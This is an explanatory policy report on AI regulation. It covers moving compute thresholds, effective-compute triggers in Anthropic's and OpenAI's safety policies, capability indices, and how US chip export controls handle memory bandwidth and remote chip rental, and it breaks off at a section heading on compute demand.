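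But under this design, a company planning a training run can't tell whether the rule will apply, because that depends on a competitor's run, and many companies keep their compute secret. An agency could collect the figures in confidence and publish one number a year. Erben and colleagues want developers to notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, which would give the agency much of this information before the runs finish.

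The threshold would also follow the largest run even if that run was wasteful. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a one-tenth threshold would be 5 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would be just above it. GPT-5, its better successor, probably took less compute and might have fallen below the threshold because xAI had used so much compute on Grok 4. A lower fraction, such as one-thirtieth, would leave more room for error but cover more models well behind the leaders.

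### Following the best open-weight model

The United States briefly adopted an export rule whose scope depended on open-weight models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. Kumar and Manning note that the Bureau of Industry and Security could also have raised or lowered the 10^26 threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, days before most companies had to comply.

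This exemption makes sense for export controls. If a foreign buyer can download a better model for free, stopping an American company from selling that buyer a worse one achieves little. In January 2025 the exemption had no practical effect, because the largest prominent open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If open-weight models keep trailing the leaders by four to ten months, a rule like this will restrict each leading model for less than a year.

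It would be a poor rule for safety duties. When someone publishes the weights of a model that can help build a biological weapon, the danger spreads, but developers of equally capable closed models would no longer have to test them. A foreign company, or a government behind it, could also loosen another country's rules by publishing a strong model.

The comparison also needs a measure of power. By training compute, Llama 3.1 405B would have set the standard at the start of 2025, even though DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well on most benchmarks. Measuring power by compute would therefore bring back the problem of algorithmic progress, while measuring it by capability would require tests that both governments and companies accept.

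### Money and tests

A threshold in dollars is easier to check than one based on a rival's training run. California and New York already limit their heavier duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a well-funded laboratory could train a leading model before its revenue reaches that level, and it would then have only the lighter duties.

Spending on training is more closely connected to the model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It adjusted the dollar figure for inflation, and from 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure. (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends attaching an update mechanism to any threshold.)

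At $3 per H100-hour and half the chip's peak speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million, so the compute condition would decide most cases today. If the price of compute keeps falling 1.4× a year, the same run will cost $100 million in about a year and a half. After that, the dollar condition would decide, and the compute a company could use without being covered would rise about 1.4× a year, or slightly faster with the inflation adjustment, which is much slower than leading training runs are growing. A spending threshold would therefore reduce false alarms only a little, and it would still miss capabilities that get cheaper.

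Capability tests can catch an efficient model, a distilled one, or one that performs well only when it runs for a long time. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* provides for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models its threshold captures. A regulator could also set a capability threshold relative to the leading model, for example by covering every model within 14 points of the best score on Epoch AI's capability index. At the recent pace, a model 14 points behind is about a year behind.

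The Commission has to find a model before it can designate it. A developer whose model is below the compute threshold has no duty to notify the Commission that the model might be dangerous, and by the time anyone tests an open-weight model, thousands of people may have downloaded it. Designation works best for well-known models that a compute threshold misses, such as DeepSeek-V3, and is much less effective for models that nobody was watching.

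### Should the number go up or down?

Most of the pressure in Europe is to raise the threshold, although better algorithms seem to be a reason to lower it. People disagree because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to keep regulators focused on the leading developers should rise as those developers' training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve.

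Article 51(3) can support either lowering or raising the threshold, since it mentions both better algorithms and the state of the art. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* favours raising it, describing the purpose of an update as continuing to single out the most advanced models.

Raising the threshold spares companies paperwork and focuses scrutiny on leading models, where new dangers usually appear first. A team of 36 people can examine 15 models a year much more thoroughly than 50. But a model can fall below a rising threshold while remaining just as dangerous.

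Suppose the largest run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that. A company trains a model, M, with 10^26 FLOP and finds that M can guide a novice through key steps toward a biological weapon. The largest run then grows 5× a year, while the compute needed to match M falls 10× a year. The last column shows a threshold that also falls 10× a year.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Rising threshold | Compute needed to match M | Falling threshold |
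|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |

The rising threshold passes M after about five months, although M hasn't changed and nobody has built a defence against it. Lawmakers can easily fix this by letting a model keep its legal status for as long as it remains available. That rule doesn't cover imitators, because by year 2 a new developer can match M with 10^24 FLOP, while the threshold is 1,250 times higher.

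Keeping the threshold at 5 × 10^25 would hardly help with the imitators. They would drop below it in under four months, compared with about two months for the rising threshold. The compute needed to reproduce a known danger is falling so quickly that only a falling threshold keeps the imitators covered.

But a falling threshold would soon cover ordinary companies. In year 2 of the example, it would cover a training run costing about $840,000. The full evaluations that the EU requires of leading developers would be disproportionate for most companies training at that scale.

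### Two thresholds with different duties

One solution is to use both moving thresholds, with different duties for each. Developers above the rising threshold would have the full set of duties, including open-ended evaluations for dangers nobody has seen before. Developers between the two thresholds would run only a short, standard test for abilities that evaluators had already found in leading models. In year 1 of the example, a company that trained an imitator of M with 10^25 FLOP would have to test whether it could help with biological weapons before publishing the weights, but wouldn't need a general risk framework.

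An agency would also need a different procedure for each number. It could calculate the upper one every year from confidential reports of the largest runs. For the lower one, it would have to estimate the least compute that can now reproduce each dangerous ability, using the smallest recent models that pass the relevant test. It could drop an ability from the list once defences were good enough, for instance after software companies had fixed the flaws that a hacking test covers.

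Setting the lower threshold too low would do less harm than setting it too high. If the compute needed to match M fell only 3× a year, the falling threshold in the table would be about 22 times lower than necessary by year 2, and many harmless models would have to take a short test. If the compute fell 60× a year, an imitator would need less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP and would escape the test. It therefore makes sense to let the lower threshold fall faster than the best estimate suggests, provided that the test is cheap.

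The EU already has part of this structure. Its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP identifies general-purpose models and brings documentation and copyright duties, but it doesn't require a test for dangerous abilities. Adding that requirement would probably take an amendment to the act, since Article 51(3) lets the Commission change thresholds but not create duties. Without such a test or a working designation system, raising the upper threshold would leave more models unchecked for dangerous abilities. The Commission's decision in February to postpone the designation criteria therefore fit poorly with a review that most participants expected to raise the upper threshold.

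Short tests also have weaknesses. Even if a model fails one because it lacks an ability, someone might add that ability later with a small amount of fine-tuning.

Even a well-run lower threshold would work for only a limited time. In the example, after four years of efficiency gains at 10× a year, a single eight-chip server could train a model matching M in about a month. At 3× a year, it could do so after a little over eight years.

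## Could a rule adjust compute for better algorithms?

A law could keep its threshold fixed but apply it to effective compute, which is a model's training compute multiplied by its efficiency gain over a stated reference, usually an older training recipe. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of 2023. The model's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms, which reaches California's and New York's thresholds, although its raw compute is a fifth of that.

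A threshold in effective compute stays at roughly the same level of capability if the reference never changes. The raw compute needed to cross it falls as methods improve. This approach doesn't require a forecast of how fast they will improve, but the gain has to be measured for every model.

### Measuring the gain

The developer first trains a series of small models with the reference recipe and fits a scaling law to the results:

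L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and A, α and the error floor E are constants. The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text and calculates how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match it:

effective compute = (A / (L_new − E))^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.05, and the fitted curve puts the old recipe's loss at 0.500 above the floor for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model's loss with the same compute is 0.461 above the floor. The gain is (0.500 / 0.461)^20, or about 5. Raising the ratio to the 20th power magnifies small errors. If the new model's loss were 0.471 above the floor, the gain would be 3.3, and if it were 0.451, 7.9. With the original losses but an α of 0.06, the gain would be 3.9.

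The old recipe's loss at that size is also an extrapolation, since few developers would pay for a full-size run with outdated methods. Matching the new model with the old recipe would take 10^26 FLOP and cost about $170 million.

An outside body checking the figure would need the code and data for the reference recipe, the results of the small runs, and enough compute to repeat some of them. It would also need the developer's records of the new run and access to the model as it was straight after pre-training, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The test text would have to stay secret so developers couldn't train on it. If the two recipes split text into tokens differently, the body would have to convert both losses to a common unit, such as error per character.

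Outsiders can do this kind of work on small models, as Patel and Han did when they compared public recipes and datasets from different years. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one two-millionth of the compute in this example.

### What AI companies did with it

Anthropic and OpenAI both used effective compute to decide when to test their models, and both later stopped. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning, and gave loss on a test set as one way to track it.

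The fourfold interval between tests fit within a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, and the tests give a warning from 10^25 upward. Anthropic tests the model at 0.9 × 10^25 and finds nothing. The next test, at 3.6 × 10^25, gives a warning while the model is still below the dangerous level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a tighter trigger, calling for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, but it didn't define effective compute.

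Anthropic loosened its rules in October 2024. It extended the three-month testing interval to six months because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. It also removed the fixed sixfold buffer, on the grounds that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the right size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger and gives the fullest definition of effective compute. A K-fold increase means that a pre-trained model has improved on relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It tracked post-training improvements by calendar time because it had no metric for them.

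OpenAI dropped its effective-compute trigger in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. That can include a distilled model that turns out much more capable than expected. The framework's list of changes doesn't mention effective compute. Elsewhere, the framework says advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities without as much training. That may explain the decision, though OpenAI didn't present it as the reason.

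Anthropic probably dropped its trigger when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The trigger is absent from the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and no changelog entry since the rewrite mentions removing it. The changelog gives no specific reason for dropping it and refers readers to a separate summary of the rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

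The new schedule is about as frequent as the old trigger would have been. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that leading developers' training compute had grown 4.2× a year and that better algorithms had added another 2.8×. Multiplied together, these give 11.8× a year, so effective compute would rise fourfold in just under seven months. The policy no longer responds automatically to a sudden jump between reports, and relies on Anthropic's judgement instead.

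The 2025 policy also used effective compute to define a dramatic acceleration in AI research. Anthropic combined the two growth rates above with an informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training, which made 35× a year in total. Two years of such progress within one year, or roughly 1,000×, would cross the threshold. A post-training estimate of 2× or 5× would have put the threshold at about 550× or 3,500×. The 2026 version refers instead to doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities. It mentions effective compute only in a footnote, as an illustration in which normal progress of 9× a year would become 81×. This threshold has no fixed number, but Anthropic still says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

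At OpenAI, raw compute now matters mainly for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the models defined in California's law and the EU's AI Act, and sorts their risks into tiers by what the models can do. It notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

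### Problems with writing it into law

A company can quietly replace an internal measure that works badly, but a law needs a figure that two competent experts would calculate the same way. They could get very different figures for effective compute by choosing different references.

Ho and colleagues calculated capability scores of 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Their average estimate of how capability rises with compute implies that GPT-5 had about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used less raw compute to train GPT-5. The ratio is about 14 if Llama 2 is the only reference family and about 280 if Llama 3.1 is.

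A developer close to a threshold would prefer a recent reference, since its measured gain would be smaller. If the developer in the opening example could compare its methods with last year's, the gain might be 1.5 instead of 5, and the model would count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A law could prevent this by naming one public recipe as the reference. But regulators would have to extrapolate further from that recipe as it aged, and the gain from a scale-dependent innovation would vary with the size of the run.

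The adjustment also depends on which tests are used and how they are weighted, and someone would have to defend the weights in court. Suppose a model's methods are twice as efficient as the reference at predicting ordinary text and 20 times as efficient at programming. If the two tests get equal weight on a logarithmic scale, the average gain is 6.3, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an adjusted total above a threshold of 10^26. If ordinary text gets three-quarters of the weight, the gain is 3.6 and the model stays below the threshold.

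Secrecy is a smaller obstacle. Competitors could infer how good a company's methods are from its efficiency gain, so few companies would want to publish it. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company redact trade secrets and details of its training methods from public risk reports. Any outside reviewers it uses receive a nearly complete version but are not allowed to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. A regulator could receive effective compute figures on similar terms, although the public couldn't check them.

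The most serious drawback of adjusting compute for better algorithms is that a developer would no longer know the figure for certain before training begins. Regulators chose raw compute partly because it is known in advance. A developer can use small runs to predict the efficiency gain, but can only measure it once the model exists, and by then a regulator could test what the model can do.

### Adding inference to the count

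Loss after pre-training is also a poor guide to how well a model performs when it reasons at length. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common forecast that predicts loss from training compute, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy on a task. Accuracy can level off while loss keeps falling, and the forecast doesn't account for how long a model reasons.

A combined score would try to include both kinds of compute:

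combined score = effective training compute × (inference multiple)^s

The inference multiple is the compute the model uses per task divided by a standard amount, and s is the exchange rate between inference and training. Toby Ord's rough formula implies an s of 0.7, which makes 100 times more inference equivalent to about 25 times more training. The token counts in Ruiloba Portilla's study imply an s of about 0.87, which makes the same inference equivalent to about 55 times more training. The rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson gives 10 to 100 times more training, if it holds for an increase that large. The combined score for the model in the opening example could therefore range from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

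Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite another attempt, which adds an adjustment for inference to an ordinary scaling law. The adjustment is hypothetical and wasn't fitted to data, and it may not work equally well for long reasoning, repeated attempts and other ways of using inference.

All these formulas would be hard to use as rules. Extra inference stops helping at a point that differs between models and tasks. Customers, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can decide after release how much inference to use. A regulator could also count the same inference twice. This would happen if it estimated a model's efficiency gain from benchmark scores achieved through long reasoning, then added a multiple for that reasoning.

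### Using a capability index instead

A capability index avoids these conversions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method of combining benchmarks, needs no information about compute, so it fully counts the capabilities of efficient and distilled models. Its data include the reasoning settings for some models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens. A regulator could require tests at a standard budget and directly measure the combined effect of training and inference.

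The combined score also seems to reflect more than skill at particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark.

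The index has its own weaknesses as a legal measure. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so a new or obscure model might have no score. The method estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change an old model's score. A law would have to freeze one version of the index or accept that a model could cross the threshold without changing. A regulator would need the hardest benchmarks to tell leading models apart, but these are also the least well measured because few models do well on them.

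A single overall score can also hide uneven abilities. Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A model that specialised in biology might have a low overall score and still be dangerous.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, reports that companies' safety frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds, which are based on tests for specific abilities. The brief says that capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk itself, and that compute is an initial filter at best. AI companies have an interest in this view, since they usually run the tests and interpret the results.

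Raw compute is still the better filter for a legislature to use before training. After training, a general capability index could help regulators find strong models that fell below the compute threshold. Regulators could then test those models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without first working out their training efficiency.

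## Do chip export controls still work when memory matters more?

Officials who write chip export controls have to decide which features of a chip to restrict. The first US rules limited arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips, which matter most in large training runs. Running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors. In 2024, Nvidia could therefore legally sell China a chip, the H20, that was poor at pre-training but about as good as the banned H100 at generating long answers.

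### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt. All the tokens in the prompt are available at once, so the chip can load each parameter from memory and use it for thousands of tokens. This keeps the processors busy, so their arithmetic speed determines how long the stage takes.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the one before. For every new token, the chip has to load all the parameters again, but it performs only about two operations with each parameter. The processors spend most of their time waiting for data, so the speed depends on memory bandwidth.

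Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, so its weights take up 70 GB. Reading a 10,000-token prompt takes 2 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^4, or 1.4 × 10^15 operations. The table divides this by each chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers. On the H100, that speed is twice the 16-bit speed developers usually quote for training. The last column is memory bandwidth divided by 70 GB, which gives the most tokens per second the chip can write for one user.

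| Chip | Trillion operations per second (8-bit) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read the prompt | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 4.7 seconds | 57 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.7 seconds | 48 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.7 seconds | 69 |

For a 1,000-token answer, the H20 and the H100 both take about 22 seconds in total. For a 10,000-token answer, the H20 takes three minutes and the H100 takes three and a half. These times are best cases, since real software rarely reaches a chip's peak speed.

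### Serving many users at once

Companies usually serve many users at once. With batching, a chip loads each parameter once and uses it to write the next token in many conversations. A batch of 30 conversations takes 30 times as much arithmetic as a single one, but no more loading. On the H20, the arithmetic takes as long as the loading at about 37 conversations, and larger batches don't produce more tokens per second. The H100 reaches that point at about 295. The H20 can therefore write at most about 2,100 tokens a second and the H100 about 14,000, which gives the H100 nearly a sevenfold advantage on large batches of short conversations.

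Long conversations remove most of that advantage. The chip also stores intermediate results (the key-value cache) for every earlier token in a conversation and reloads them for each new token. Separate conversations generally can't share this cache. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, a 10,000-token conversation needs about 1.6 GB of cache in 8-bit form. After storing the weights, an H20 has room for 15 such conversations and an H100 for six. With their memory full, the H20 generates about 630 tokens a second in total and the H100 about 250.

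Companies usually spread a large model over several chips, which leaves more room for conversations. A server with eight H20s could hold about 425 conversations of this length, and one with eight H100s about 350. Both would generate roughly 14,000 tokens a second at best, even though the H20s have only 15% of the H100s' arithmetic speed. The H20 has a further advantage with mixture-of-experts models, which keep all their parameters in memory but use only a few for each token. In 8-bit form, DeepSeek-V3 fits on eight H20s but not on eight H100s.

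Reasoning models and agents routinely produce these long texts. Reinforcement learning does too, so the H20 is also useful for part of training, but it is much worse at pre-training. Training the example model, which requires 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would take 10,000 H20s about 94 days, compared with 14 days for 10,000 H100s.

A company can also use the two kinds of chip together, processing prompts on chips with fast arithmetic and generating responses on chips with high memory bandwidth. In 2024, Moonshot AI described Mooncake, a system that separates these two stages. This arrangement lets a small number of restricted chips make a large stock of H20s more useful.

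### What each US rule restricted

| Date | What the rule limited | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links | Equally fast chips with slower links |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic speed, in total and per unit of chip area | Memory bandwidth |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory sold as a separate part | The same memory attached to a permitted chip |
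| April 2025 | The H20 and chips with similar memory or link bandwidth | Sales under licence, which the government soon allowed |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth together | H200s, case by case |
| November 2026 | Total arithmetic speed that data centres provide to Chinese companies | Smaller amounts at separate sites, and memory bandwidth |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began the series of chip controls. Its limit on links between chips applied to those that exchange at least 600 GB of data a second with chips "other than volatile memories", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Volatile memory holds a model's weights while the model runs, so the rule explicitly excluded memory bandwidth. A chip also had to exceed an arithmetic limit before it needed a licence. Nvidia responded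 by making the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek used the H800 to train DeepSeek-V3.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test for links with a limit on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the H800 had nearly the same, both far above the new limit of 4,800. The bureau also added a density limit, based on TPP per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a few large ones. Even a chip with a TPP of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

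The rule also created a lower tier for weaker data-centre chips. Sellers could export these to China without a licence if they notified the bureau and it didn't object within 25 days. The tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 narrowly misses both thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The bureau chose these limits to cover chips still useful for training advanced AI, and it set no limit on memory.

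In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth this memory provides. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, which also need the memory. It didn't stop sales of Nvidia's H20, which came with 96 GB already attached.

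The government closed that gap in April 2025 by requiring licences for the H20, AMD's MI308 and their equivalents. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected the requirement to result in a $5.5 billion charge. Nvidia's securities filing said the requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government had therefore begun to restrict whole chips because of their memory bandwidth, but it published no general limit. But in July it said it would grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales.

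The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) finally set a threshold for memory bandwidth, but in a rule that loosened export controls. Before January 2026, the bureau presumed it would deny licences to export restricted chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, just qualifies. So does Nvidia's H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth. Nine months after restricting the H20 for its bandwidth, the government was willing to license a chip that is better at both stages of inference.

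The rule also limits volume. The total TPP of a product shipped to China can't exceed half of the total shipped to American customers since the product came out. If Americans had bought a million H200s, exporters could send China up to 500,000, which together would have as much arithmetic speed as about 3.3 million H20s. Exporters must also show that these sales won't delay American orders, have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, and list any remote users in China and several other countries. The more lenient policy covers only chips going to sites in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, the bureau will still refuse by default.

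### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to import a chip if it can use one over the internet. In 2023, the bureau cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were located, and asked cloud providers to comment on further rules. It became unclear whether the extension still applied after the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework in 2025, but guidance from 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned.

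Sales records reveal little about how many chips Chinese companies use in this way. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from customers billed in Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025. Nvidia said that it almost always shipped these products elsewhere and that 99% of its controlled data-centre revenue billed there came from American customers. Neither figure shows where the chips end up or who rents them.

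The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed chip rental in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on shipments. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a restricted chip will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception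 for American-owned companies.

Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, they would perform about 10^24 FLOP a month, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little over three months. Chinese customers could also rent up to that amount at each of several unconnected sites. Capacity split this way would be of little use for a large pre-training run but would work well for inference.

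The new limit again does not count memory. About 5,070 H20s have the same total TPP as 760 H100s but eight times the memory bandwidth. The rule may not cover H20s, because it applies to chips that exceed the 2023 limits. Morrison Foerster notes that it also exempts high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The rule covers remote use, much of which is inference, but the bureau based the limit on a measure suited to training. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main issues.

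### What Congress may add

Congress is considering stricter controls of its own. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described a move in July to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach them, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the package.

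The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The ban would change little at first. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. It exceeds both January limits, so the bureau already refuses licences for it by default. But the administration has changed its policy on chips for China several times since April 2025, and the act would stop it from relaxing this part on its own.

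### Does efficiency defeat the controls?

Critics of the controls argue that better algorithms let Chinese developers manage with the chips they can get. A cluster of 10,000 H20s running at half its peak speed could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about 52 days. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model a year later in about five days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues separately that the controls both encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune reported. The bureau's own 2024 rule describes China's efforts to fund domestic suppliers of chip-making equipment in response to US restrictions.

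Supporters of the controls reply that a country's total compute determines how much it can do with a model. Suppose one country has a million H100s and another has 100,000, all running at 10% of peak speed. If a hard task for an AI agent takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the first country can complete about 430,000 tasks a day and the second about 43,000. If a better method then cuts the compute per task by a factor of 10, both countries can complete ten times as many tasks. The second can now complete as many as the first could before, but it still has a tenth as many agents working for it. The same applies to the number of users it can serve and the number of experiments its researchers can run. On this view, the controls matter more as countries find more uses for AI, provided that efficiency doesn't reduce the total demand for compute.

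Chip export controls can only delay a country from reaching a given capability. Faster algorithmic progress shortens that delay, but it doesn't narrow the gap in how many agents each side can run. Controls are therefore much better at limiting how many copies of a model can search for software flaws at once than at stopping a country from ever building such a model.

The critics' best-known example, DeepSeek-V3, is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which had nearly all the arithmetic speed of an H100 and were legal to export until late 2023. Its success therefore shows what efficient methods can do with good chips that an early rule failed to cover, but shows much less about what DeepSeek could have done under the later rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been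 money.

More recent evidence also suggests that chips are a real constraint. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times report from November 2026, cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the strongest Chinese models, so efficient methods evidently haven't eliminated the company's need for those chips. If each release still came as close to the leading models as before, doubling a six-month interval would make Moonshot's latest model three months older on average, a substantial addition to the six to eight months by which Chinese models usually trail.

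This forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a complete loss of access, which the November rule doesn't impose. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, which the bureau could grant. It is hard to tell how much of the existing delay comes from export controls, because Chinese developers also have less money than their American competitors.

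The argument about efficiency does apply fully to the new limit on remote use. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on 760 H100s would take more than eight years today. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, training an equally capable model in two years will take about a month on the same chips, and a company could rent them without anyone needing a licence. The bureau would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent this. The limit is much tighter for running models. At 10% of peak speed, 760 H100s can complete only about 325 of the hard tasks a day, which might be enough for a small hacking team but is far too few for a company with millions of customers.

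## Does efficiency lower the total demand for compute?

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each piece of AI work, but cheaper work attracts more customers and more ambitious uses. Total demand for compute can therefore rise or fall. Which way it goes affects how well chip controls work, because withholding chips from a country achieves little if the world has a large surplus.

### From coal to computing

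In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England burned far more coal after James Watt's steam engine cut the amount needed for a given job. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains that cheaper power had made coal worth using in industries that had never used it before. In economics, a rebound is the extra use that follows an efficiency gain. The Jevons effect is a rebound large enough to increase total use.

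Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If e is 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.5%. Suppose efficiency rises by a factor of A, so that each task takes 1/A as much compute, and AI companies pass the whole saving on to customers. If e stays constant, customers buy A^e times as many tasks, and total compute changes by a factor of

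A^e × (1/A) = A^(e − 1)

With A = 3 and e = 1.5, customers buy 5.2 times as many tasks, and total compute rises to 1.7 times its earlier level. With e = 0.7, they buy only 2.2 times as many, and total compute falls to 0.72 of its earlier level. If e is 1, total compute doesn't change.

The formula assumes that the price of compute stays the same, which requires chipmakers to supply as much as customers want, and they can't do that within a few months. If the supply of chips is fixed, the rental price of compute changes instead, by a factor of A^((e − 1)/e). With A = 3, rents rise 44% if e is 1.5 and fall 38% if e is 0.7. Changes in chip rents can therefore also be evidence of whether efficiency raises or lowers demand for compute.

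### Why cheaper AI might raise spending

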